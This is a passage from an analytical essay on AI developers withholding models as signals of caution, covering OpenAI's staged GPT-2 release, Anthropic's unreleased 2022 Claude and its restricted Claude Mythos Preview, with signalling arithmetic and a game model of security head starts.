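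Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made an early attempt to replicate the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy described spending around 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project, with Google donating most of the computing power. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. In August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size.

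Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's graduates of Brown University with no previous experience with language models, built their own version of GPT-2. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, they adapted the published code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most of the standard datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They published the weights, arguing that many others could build such a model and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put downloads of their dataset at close to 500,000 a month.

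Other groups were building comparable systems. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had made Grover, the start-up AI21 Labs had made a text generator called HAIM, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. By November, OpenAI had acknowledged that other developers had released larger models than its own, but it kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

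The nine-month delay therefore kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months. Even during those months, the delay mainly held back people without much money. Howard thought the most likely serious abuse was a foreign government expanding its disinformation campaigns, and $100,000 would not stop a government. Zelikman conceded much the same about states and large corporations. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's four partners could do such research with the full model, but most other researchers could not.

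However, six months was longer than Howard's couple of months, partly because other developers also held back. Hugging Face, AI21 and the makers of Grover all temporarily withheld their largest models. A developer can't decide alone how long a model stays out of circulation, because anyone able to copy it can release the copy. If OpenAI's example persuaded some of these developers to wait, it achieved more than withholding GPT-2 alone could have.

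Easy replication also makes a delay harder to interpret. In the worked example, a cautious developer withheld its model partly because it valued the harm avoided at 60. But withholding a model avoids only the harm that its release would add. If somebody else will publish an equivalent within months, that figure shrinks, and the cautious developer's calculation starts to resemble the reckless one's. By the autumn of 2019, even deep concern about misuse gave a lab little extra reason to hold GPT-2 back.

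### What OpenAI gave up

The premise that the developer has a model to launch is the easiest of the five to confirm here. OpenAI's partners had used the full model before November, and after that anyone could download it. OpenAI also had enough computers to release it, because publishing a file requires almost none.

It is much less clear that OpenAI would have gained from a prompt release. It had no product to sell in February 2019 and would have given GPT-2 away, as it eventually did, so it lost almost no revenue by waiting. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Gradient, was sad about the "tinkerers" who could have built applications on the model. That was a real loss, but it fell mainly on the tinkerers.

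The cost doesn't have to be money, though, since a research lab may value its standing among scientists as much as a company values sales. OpenAI kept most of the scientific credit because it had published the paper, the test scores and hundreds of samples, but it lost goodwill. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which uses GPT-2 as a case study, points out that the field expected researchers to share their models. OpenAI also needed that goodwill to hire from the same community, and its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

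Lost goodwill is an awkward costly signal, however. Many researchers were angry because they did not believe the safety explanation. If they had believed it, they would have been less angry, and much of the loss that was supposed to convince them would have disappeared. The remaining loss would have come from objections to closed research itself, which the EFF would have raised however sincere OpenAI was. OpenAI also gained press coverage and perhaps donations. Nobody has measured these gains or the lost goodwill, so OpenAI could have lost little overall or even benefited.

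The evidence favors OpenAI's claim that safety was the real reason, though this is harder to settle. Nearly a year before GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. Stronger evidence is that it eventually published the weights, which a company using safety as an excuse to protect a trade secret would have kept. The demonstration for journalists suggests that OpenAI also wanted attention, which is compatible with a concern for safety.

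A less cautious lab would probably have published GPT-2 at once, since that was the custom. Lowe mentioned a researcher who pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had announced a very realistic speech generator without discussing the ethics. Yet the custom was weaker in industry than in universities, and an incautious company with commercial plans might have withheld GPT-2 without announcing it. So the episode is fair evidence that OpenAI in 2019 would break with its peers over a speculative harm, but it provides very little evidence of how OpenAI would behave with revenue at stake.

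In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its next model, GPT-3, without releasing the weights. Withholding them now served both safety and profit, since OpenAI could block abusers and charge customers. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, later announced plans for another open language model, calling it "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### How later readers have used the case

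The harms that OpenAI had feared did not arrive in 2019. After about two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, looked back on the decision. Clark thought that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology would come true at some point, but that forecasters had a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He therefore considered imagined future risks a shaky basis for policy. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

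A company's caution can be sincere even if its forecast was wrong. It can overestimate a danger and still be willing to give something up to avoid it, which is the trait observers want to know about. But repeated false alarms would make the next warning less useful to anyone deciding what to do about the model itself.

In 2025 OpenAI explained the decision in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. It had thought the only way to prepare was to practise on existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", citing GPT-2 as the example. It had since come to expect gradual progress, in which a developer learns by releasing each system and watching how people use it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*,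 Zvi quoted another wording of the passage that called the caution "disproportionate", and warned against concluding that OpenAI had looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the 2019 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that the staged release was entirely consistent with OpenAI's current approach, since the company had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

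The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The announcement was about spam, fake news and impersonation, and didn't mention a sudden jump. OpenAI's version has some basis too, since Clark told MIT Technology Review that August that anyone who hoped to build AGI would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The staged release was therefore partly a rehearsal, which makes it less informative to outsiders, because rehearsing is easiest when little depends on it.

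The dispute also raises the question of whose caution the staged release revealed. Seven people signed the February announcement. By the time OpenAI reinterpreted it in 2025, at least five had left: Brundage, Clark, Ilya Sutskever, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. Clark and the Amodeis had gone to Anthropic. A signal of a company's caution goes out of date when the people who made the decision leave, and in this case observers may have learned more about the future leaders of a competitor than about OpenAI.

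When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, commentators compared the decision to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Scientific American said GPT-2 was the last system a major developer had judged too dangerous for the public. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* stressed that Anthropic could point to real software flaws as evidence, while OpenAI had mostly worried about fake text. The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) was inclined to think OpenAI had been sincere, but called its caution "born out of ignorance". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* traced Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's early release strategy, but said the caution might be justified.

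Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, was harsher in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He noticed the overlap in names and accused the group of using the same tactic for seven years, which was to scare people, collect the hype, and then release. The overlap is real, but it fits a kinder explanation equally well, that the same people had the same worry twice. The eventual release isn't evidence for either explanation, because a staged release that goes to plan also ends with publication.

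## A launch forgone in private: the early Claude of 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 but kept it in-house without telling the public. OpenAI, by contrast, had said on the day it unveiled GPT-2 in 2019 that it was holding the model back. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment across the technology industry. If Anthropic's account is right, it gave up far more than OpenAI had in 2019. But outsiders could conclude nothing from the decision until they learned of it, mainly from Anthropic.

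### What Anthropic has said, and when

The first public account was two sentences in Anthropic's long essay *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. Anthropic mentioned the episode while explaining that, to avoid speeding up progress, it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable.

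Perrigo gave a fuller account in *Inside Anthropic*, published in TIME in 2024. He dated the decision to the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude. Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it and chose to do more internal safety testing instead. He also wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. ChatGPT came out about three months later. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, but "not totally clear-cut".

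Amodei has told the story at least twice since. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations event in early 2025, he described a delay of roughly six months and gave both reasons. In February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath, he emphasized the race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave Anthropic too little time.

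| Account | When Anthropic had the model | Why it waited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Spring 2022 | To put safety research first, while Claude was further ahead of public systems |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Summer 2022 | To test its safety, and for fear of triggering a race |
| Amodei at CFR, early 2025 | "Just before ChatGPT" | Unsure of its safety, and of wanting to start a race |
| Amodei on the podcast, February 2026 | Before ChatGPT | For fear of an arms race that would leave too little time |

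The dates determine how long Anthropic waited before opening Claude to customers generally in March 2023. A six-month wait would have begun in September 2022, which roughly fits Perrigo's version, but a model trained in the spring would have gone unreleased for most of a year. Both could be true if Anthropic kept improving the spring model and did not seriously consider a launch until the summer, in which case the shorter figure is the fair measure of the wait.

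The two reasons are compatible, but they imply different launch times. A company waiting for test results would launch when the tests were done, whereas one afraid of starting a race could launch as soon as somebody else had started it. Amodei's account suggests that the race determined the timing. According to NDTV, he said on the podcast that Anthropic waited until someone else launched, concluded that the arms race had begun, and decided that it could now release its model. The 2023 essay also tied the timing to what other companies had made public. Anthropic may well have spent the intervening months on safety testing, but that testing does not seem to have determined when it launched.

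Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic. Perrigo spent three days at the company's headquarters and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees. The profile disclosed that TIME's co-owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which had invested in Anthropic. A paper that Anthropic researchers published in April 2022 supports part of the account. It describes training a chat assistant to be helpful and harmless, so the company had a chatbot of some kind by then. The paper doesn't establish why the public never got to use it.

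### CSET's reading of the delay

The CSET brief of October 2023 compared two attempts by AI companies to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 that March, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them, while Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the delay was the more successful signal. They argued that by waiting until another company had a similarly capable product on the market, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused elsewhere. They saw no plan to recover the lost revenue through a larger market share, and believed Anthropic was trying to promote norms of responsible release.

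They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost that Anthropic could not offset over time. In Quek's account, the receiver judges such a signal by estimating future payments. For Anthropic, the lost sales were still to come in the summer of 2022, but no outside receiver was watching then. When readers of the essay found out in March 2023, Anthropic had already begun to deploy Claude, so the missed months were a sunk cost from their position.

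The correction makes the delay a stronger signal in one way and a weaker one in another. A sender can stop paying installments, but it can't take back a cost it has already paid. However, a finished delay doesn't commit the company to anything. Once Anthropic released Claude in 2023, observers could no longer judge its caution by whether it kept holding the model back.

Part of the loss continued. If the delay handed the consumer market to OpenAI, Anthropic kept losing business long after the launch and could not choose to stop. That is a true installment cost, of the kind Quek considers most solid because the sender can't default on it.

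Anthropic may have been able to offset some of the cost of holding Claude back. Perrigo reported that many people in the AI-safety community took the decision as a signal that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim, and that they found Amodei's warnings more credible than Altman's as a result. Such a reputation helps a company hire researchers and get a hearing from officials. Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was to show that safer technology makes more money. A company with that strategy expects to earn back at least some of the cost of its caution.

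A patient but reckless company might make the same bet. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They conclude that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to the task. An aggressive state would willingly accept either cost to look restrained, because it would benefit later, once it was too strong to stop. An AI company in 2022 had no comparable reward within reach, so the argument applies to it only weakly. Still, it suggests that the delay is better evidence against short-term greed than against long-term ambition.

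### Altman's objection

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out, and she had publicly praised the company's closest rival at its expense. The New York Times reported that Altman told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded her. He thought the brief was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the brief as an academic paper about how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. She had written it as a CSET director, for policymakers.

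Toner later said that Altman had then misled other directors to try to get her off the board. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 because it had lost trust in him, for reasons that went well beyond the paper. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

Altman reportedly complained about the damage to OpenAI without disputing the facts about Claude, so his complaint has little bearing on whether Anthropic was being cautious. It does suggest that a reputation for caution is valuable to these companies, as signalling theory requires, because Altman expected the comparison to matter to a regulator. The brief is also harder to dismiss as flattery because Toner helped oversee OpenAI and had no obvious reason to promote a competitor.

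### A decision nobody could see

A costly signal needs an observer, and in 2022 there were hardly any. Secrecy might make the decision more impressive, since people who do good in secret are presumably not seeking applause. The earlier worked example supports that idea up to a point. In it, launching was worth 100, a cautious developer valued the avoided harm at 60, and being seen as certainly cautious was worth 70. If the decision stays secret forever, the reputation is worth nothing. Withholding is then worth only 60 to the cautious developer, so even that developer launches. Only a company that valued avoiding the harm more than the entire launch would withhold, so secret restraint would be very strong evidence of caution.

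But a company can expect to tell the story one day. Let q be the probability that it eventually does so and that everyone believes it. Withholding is then worth 60 + 70q to a cautious developer and 70q to a reckless one. The cautious developer withholds if

60 + 70q > 100, so q > 4/7, or about 0.57.

The reckless developer never withholds, because 70q can't exceed 70. If observers could later see the original decision clearly, a late disclosure would therefore let them tell the two types of developer apart almost as well as an announcement at the time.

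Observers can't look back in this way because they hear only the disclosure, and by then the developer gives up nothing by making it. Every AI company has kept models internal for months because they had faults or because it lacked the computers to serve them. Any of these companies can later say that it was being careful. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are cautious and all 50 once held back a model for safety, while 30 of the 50 reckless developers once left a model unused for ordinary reasons. If all 80 say they held a model back for safety, the probability that any one of them is cautious is 50/80, or about 0.63. That is somewhat higher than the initial 0.5, but well short of proof.

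Hindsight adds to the problem because a company can choose which of its old decisions to talk about. If ChatGPT had flopped, "we had a chatbot first and didn't launch it" would have impressed nobody. After ChatGPT succeeded, Anthropic could use the same sentence to tell investors that it had been technically ahead and everyone else that it was principled. Amodei has also used the delay to answer sceptics. At CFR, he brought it up after the moderator said that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". On the podcast, according to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews, Kamath suggested that Anthropic would be more credible if it admitted to its profit motive. Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done, starting with the delay of Claude.

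Still, the evidence for the early Claude is better than a bare claim made years later. Anthropic first disclosed the decision within a year, in a brief mention in a passage about something else, which is not how companies normally seek publicity. Dozens of employees knew in 2022 what the model could do, so lying about it would have been risky. One outsider has also described discussing Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. This person came away believing that the company would build frontier models for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to go first. The recollection was written down later, so it is weaker evidence than a document from the time, but it matches what Anthropic was doing that month.

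Secrecy also worked against Anthropic's own purpose. If it wanted to prevent a race, it needed to reassure its rivals. In Kydd's account, trustworthy states reassure each other by making concessions that the other side can see, and a concession OpenAI did not know about could not reassure it. But Anthropic may have had no good alternative. If it had announced that it had a remarkable chatbot and would not launch it, every competitor would have learned that such a chatbot was possible, and the announcement alone might have started the race.

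### What the delay cost

Perrigo wrote that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", but gave no calculation. According to NDTV, Amodei said on the podcast that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it. Both estimates depend on what would have happened if Claude had come out first. It might have become the household name that ChatGPT did. But OpenAI might have launched a few weeks later and overtaken it, or Anthropic, a start-up of 50 people, might have struggled to serve the demand. The size of the loss depends heavily on whether Anthropic could have run Claude for millions of users.

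What a sacrifice reveals about the person making it depends on what they expected to lose, so even a perfect estimate of the actual loss would measure the wrong thing. Someone who gives away a lottery ticket that later wins a million dollars has not shown a million dollars' worth of generosity. In the summer of 2022, no chatbot of this kind had yet been a mass-market success, and OpenAI later presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview. The expected loss was therefore probably much smaller than the billions that hindsight suggests.

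The expected loss from withholding Claude was not trivial, however. Perrigo wrote that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune. Anthropic's fear of setting off a race also implies that it expected people to notice a launch. That fear is weaker evidence of a large expected loss than it might seem, since rival laboratories could have noticed a launch that the public ignored. But attention from either group would clearly have been useful to a young company that needed to raise a great deal of money.

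The early Claude is one of the few cases that offer a comparison for judging whether a less cautious developer would have launched, because OpenAI had a similar product at almost the same time and released it. This is good evidence that Anthropic had a real choice, but weaker evidence that only caution could explain holding back, since Google also had chatbots that it had not released.

Amodei's estimate of the benefit is modest: he said on the podcast that the world "gained a few months". This fits the three months between Perrigo's date for the decision and ChatGPT's release. As with GPT-2, one developer's restraint could last only until another caught up.

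### Whether word of Claude reached OpenAI

The gain would be even smaller if Claude helped bring about ChatGPT. According to a theory circulated online, people at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude, were impressed, and built ChatGPT largely in response. Support for this theory is thin, and one person who proposed it called it a best guess among many possible explanations, with a probability of only about 30%.

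There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that competition with Anthropic affected the timing of ChatGPT's launch. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told employees that they would have to launch one within weeks, using a model the company already had. This does not show that anyone at OpenAI had seen Claude, or that OpenAI would otherwise have waited long. The company also wanted to learn from users before it released GPT-4.

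If the rumours did hasten ChatGPT, OpenAI had learned of Anthropic's capability without learning of its restraint, and the delay partly defeated its own purpose. A rival that hears only that a competitor has a chatbot will assume a launch is coming and try to launch first. Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that this criticises the result of the delay and not the motive, since Anthropic may still have shown restraint by not rushing out a product, even if OpenAI felt pressured. The criticism would have more force if Anthropic had been showing Claude to outsiders freely, because that would have conflicted with the company's statement in its 2023 essay that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it published nothing.

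### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), an interview with one of the company's co-founders, Mann recalled that with Opus, the largest version, "we were finally at the frontier". This was a problem for some people who had followed Anthropic since 2022, because they had understood that the company would stay close to the frontier for the sake of its research but would not push it forward with a release.

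The critics say that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave this impression to early investors, employees and others. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and further models that it said advanced the frontier, and it never clearly acknowledged that its policy had changed. The outsider who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 understood the policy the same way, and thought the first two releases of Claude were consistent with it. On this reading, Anthropic first applied the policy when it delayed Claude in 2022 and broke it when it released Claude 3.

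The written record gives the critics weaker support than their own recollections do. Anthropic's 2023 essay said that the company did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities, but that statement promised nothing about releases. The essay explained that Anthropic finally deployed Claude because the gap between it and public systems had become smaller. Read literally, this means that Claude was still somewhat ahead, so even then Anthropic was not following a strict rule against advancing the public frontier. The essay also anticipated commitments that outsiders could check, but these concerned meeting safety standards above certain levels of capability and would not have required Anthropic to stay behind its competitors.

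Defenders also argue that company leaders often describe what they currently intend, and some listeners mistake this for a promise. An intention not to start a race also loses its purpose once the race has begun. By 2024 OpenAI, Google and others were already competing hard, and Anthropic had argued from the start that useful safety research requires frontier models. Staying in second place indefinitely might have left it with less money for that research and less influence over how others behaved.

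Mann offered a further defence when his interviewer raised the charge that Anthropic frightens people to get attention. He said the company had built a prototype of a consumer product in which Claude operates the user's computer, but could not get it to meet its safety bar, so it released the tool only as a sample for programmers and passed up the chance to promote it to everyone. This is some evidence that Anthropic still held products back after it reached the frontier, but it has the same weakness as the story of the first Claude, since a co-founder told it in reply to a sceptic.

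The disagreement is partly about what kind of company the 2022 delay revealed. Patell and Guest point out that signalling models usually treat the sender's type as fixed, but real intentions can change when new people take over or the same people come to want different things. They are writing about states, but the point could also apply to Anthropic, which grew from about 50 to about 500 employees between the delay and Perrigo's profile and had raised more than $7 billion. New leadership can't explain any change in its conduct, because Amodei ran the company throughout. Either his priorities shifted as Anthropic grew, or they stayed the same and led to a different decision once being first no longer meant starting the race.

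The second explanation is simpler, and it limits what observers can infer from the delay. Anthropic was willing to let a rival be the first to launch a new kind of product, but the 2022 episode did not test whether it would accept falling behind after rivals had launched. The critics' complaint is stronger when applied to private assurances. If Anthropic's leaders did tell investors and recruits that the company would not push the frontier, they gained trust without binding themselves, because there was no published commitment anyone could hold them to. If they had published the rule in 2022, they would have had to either break it publicly or explain why it no longer applied when they released Claude 3.

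## Access for selected partners: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview almost the opposite way from the early Claude. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the model was too skilled at attacking software for general release, published a long account of what it could do, and gave selected organisations access, free at first and later for a fee. Dozens of organisations have used the model, so there is little doubt that it worked. It is harder to establish how much Anthropic gave up, because the company could still sell the model, help defend other people's software, and end the restriction when it chose.

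### Who got the model, and at what price

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were all to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and fix the flaws they found before attackers had a comparable model. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

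Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. That was five times the standard price of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic was selling to the public by the start of June.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict access did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in the same card it rated the model's catastrophic risks as low. A voluntary restriction is better evidence of caution than one required by a rule. But Anthropic could also lift a voluntary restriction at any time, and its April announcement named no test that the model's safeguards had to pass first.

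On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The company wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Fable 5 routes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, while vetted partners get Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that at least 95% of early Fable sessions did not use the weaker model. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released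 Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier.

The statements of 2 June and 9 June are hard to reconcile, but one plausible explanation is that Anthropic was able to launch sooner by accepting less precise safeguards. It had written that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise. For Fable 5, Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and would divert some legitimate work to the weaker model. Outsiders can't tell whether this choice or the coming share sale determined the launch date, because Anthropic had not committed itself to a test.

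The less guarded version is still restricted, after an interruption that summer under US export controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor that only vetted organisations can use and again shares its underlying model with a public Fable version.

| Date (2026) | Who had access | Price per million tokens, in / out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | None |
| 7 April | Over 50 organisations: Mythos Preview | Free at first, then $25 / $125 |
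| 9 June | The public: Fable 5. Vetted partners: Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 for both |
| November | Vetted organisations: Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

Anthropic therefore withheld a Mythos-class model from the public for nine weeks after the announcement, or fifteen weeks counting from the start of internal use. Since then it has withheld only certain abilities.

### How dangerous the model was

Breaking into a system requires finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. Independent evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap forward is much stronger for building attacks than for finding flaws.

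The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model soon after the announcement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human professional. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. In May, Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version captured the same network in 6 of 10 attempts,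 and a second network, which no earlier model had captured, in 3 of 10.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure skill at building attacks. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some commentators had called the two models equal, but several of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

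Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 22 security flaws after a search with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports 271 more from its first search with Mythos Preview. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity. One such flaw is usually not enough to break into Firefox, because attackers must get through several layers of protection.

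However, the comparison between 22 and 271 makes the model look better than it is. Over the same months, Mozilla greatly improved the software that guides the models through its code and checks what they report. It also used other models in this system to find several dozen flaws that it fixed in April. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

Epoch AI found that serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Higher spending may also explain part of this rise, since older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw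 no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, tested this more directly. Fort isolated the relevant code from flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, one small model identified the whole problem and another reported no flaw. After a critic's challenge, Fort also ran six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one reliably recognised that the flaw was gone, and a tool that keeps reporting repaired flaws would give its users too many false reports to check.

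Selecting the right section of code is also a large part of the work. Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, reports in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) that it gave five models the entire files containing the same two flaws. None found either flaw reliably in eight attempts. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty section of the FreeBSD code, all three leading commercial models identified the problem every time. AISLE then built a simple program to narrow down the code. Its *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using very small models, without anyone telling it where to look.

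Cheap models with good software around them can therefore find at least some of what Mythos Preview found. But Fort did not test whether they could build a working attack from start to finish, and thought Mythos-class models were distinctly better at the inventive part of that work. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that making them widely available would force everyone to fix software much faster.

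Anthropic was restricting something dangerous, but the danger fell mostly on other people, so a reckless company could have ignored it, though it is less clear that one would have. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, whose abilities were close to those of the early Mythos Preview, and no disaster followed. But GPT-5.5 was weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received, and Axios noted that OpenAI also gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models. If Anthropic's main rival was restricting access in much the same way, the restrictions don't distinguish the two companies.

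### Why a head start can be worth giving

Early access can protect people whatever the developer's motive. The EFF's objection to comparing GPT-2 with responsible disclosure doesn't apply here, because software flaws can be fixed. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. This waiting period works less well when attackers can use AI to find the same flaw.

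Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, propose controlling access to the AI model instead of information about the flaw. They model this as a game in which the developer moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model to themselves. If it chooses zero, everyone gets the model at once. The developer can also impose an embargo, which leaves both defenders and attackers with the previous model.

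Defenders and attackers then race over each flaw. A defender has to find it, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a repair the defender has shipped. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the model it has. Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of building an attack at 26% for an attacker with Mythos Preview, so that step takes about 3.8 weeks on average (1/0.26). With Opus 4.6, the chance is 14% and the step takes about 7.1 weeks.

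Adding up the average times for all the steps, with one week for shipping, shows why it matters who has the model.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a repair after | Attacker has a working attack after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

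The gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities matters more than how high those abilities are. A better model saves the attacker 4.6 weeks but the defender only 3. Defenders therefore end up worse off if everybody gets the model, and ahead if only they get it.

The result is similar in the full game, where users take time to install patches and the attacker can reverse-engineer them. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which is negative because it mostly counts damage, barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the attacker stays one model behind, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

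To find the best length for the head start, Landolt and colleagues subtract a cost for every week the developer keeps the model from the public:

developer's payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay).

With two contested flaws and a penalty of 0.05 per week of delay, the payoff is highest with a head start of 24 weeks, or 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, the defender gains 3.48 and the delay penalty is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

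These durations are rough. There are no public data from which to estimate companies' losses, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of weekly costs and picked one at which the best head start was neither zero nor the longest possible. The success rates came from five copies of the language model GPT-5.1, which played different security experts and read published test results. The case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the success rates within their range of uncertainty, a head start was still the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95% of trials.

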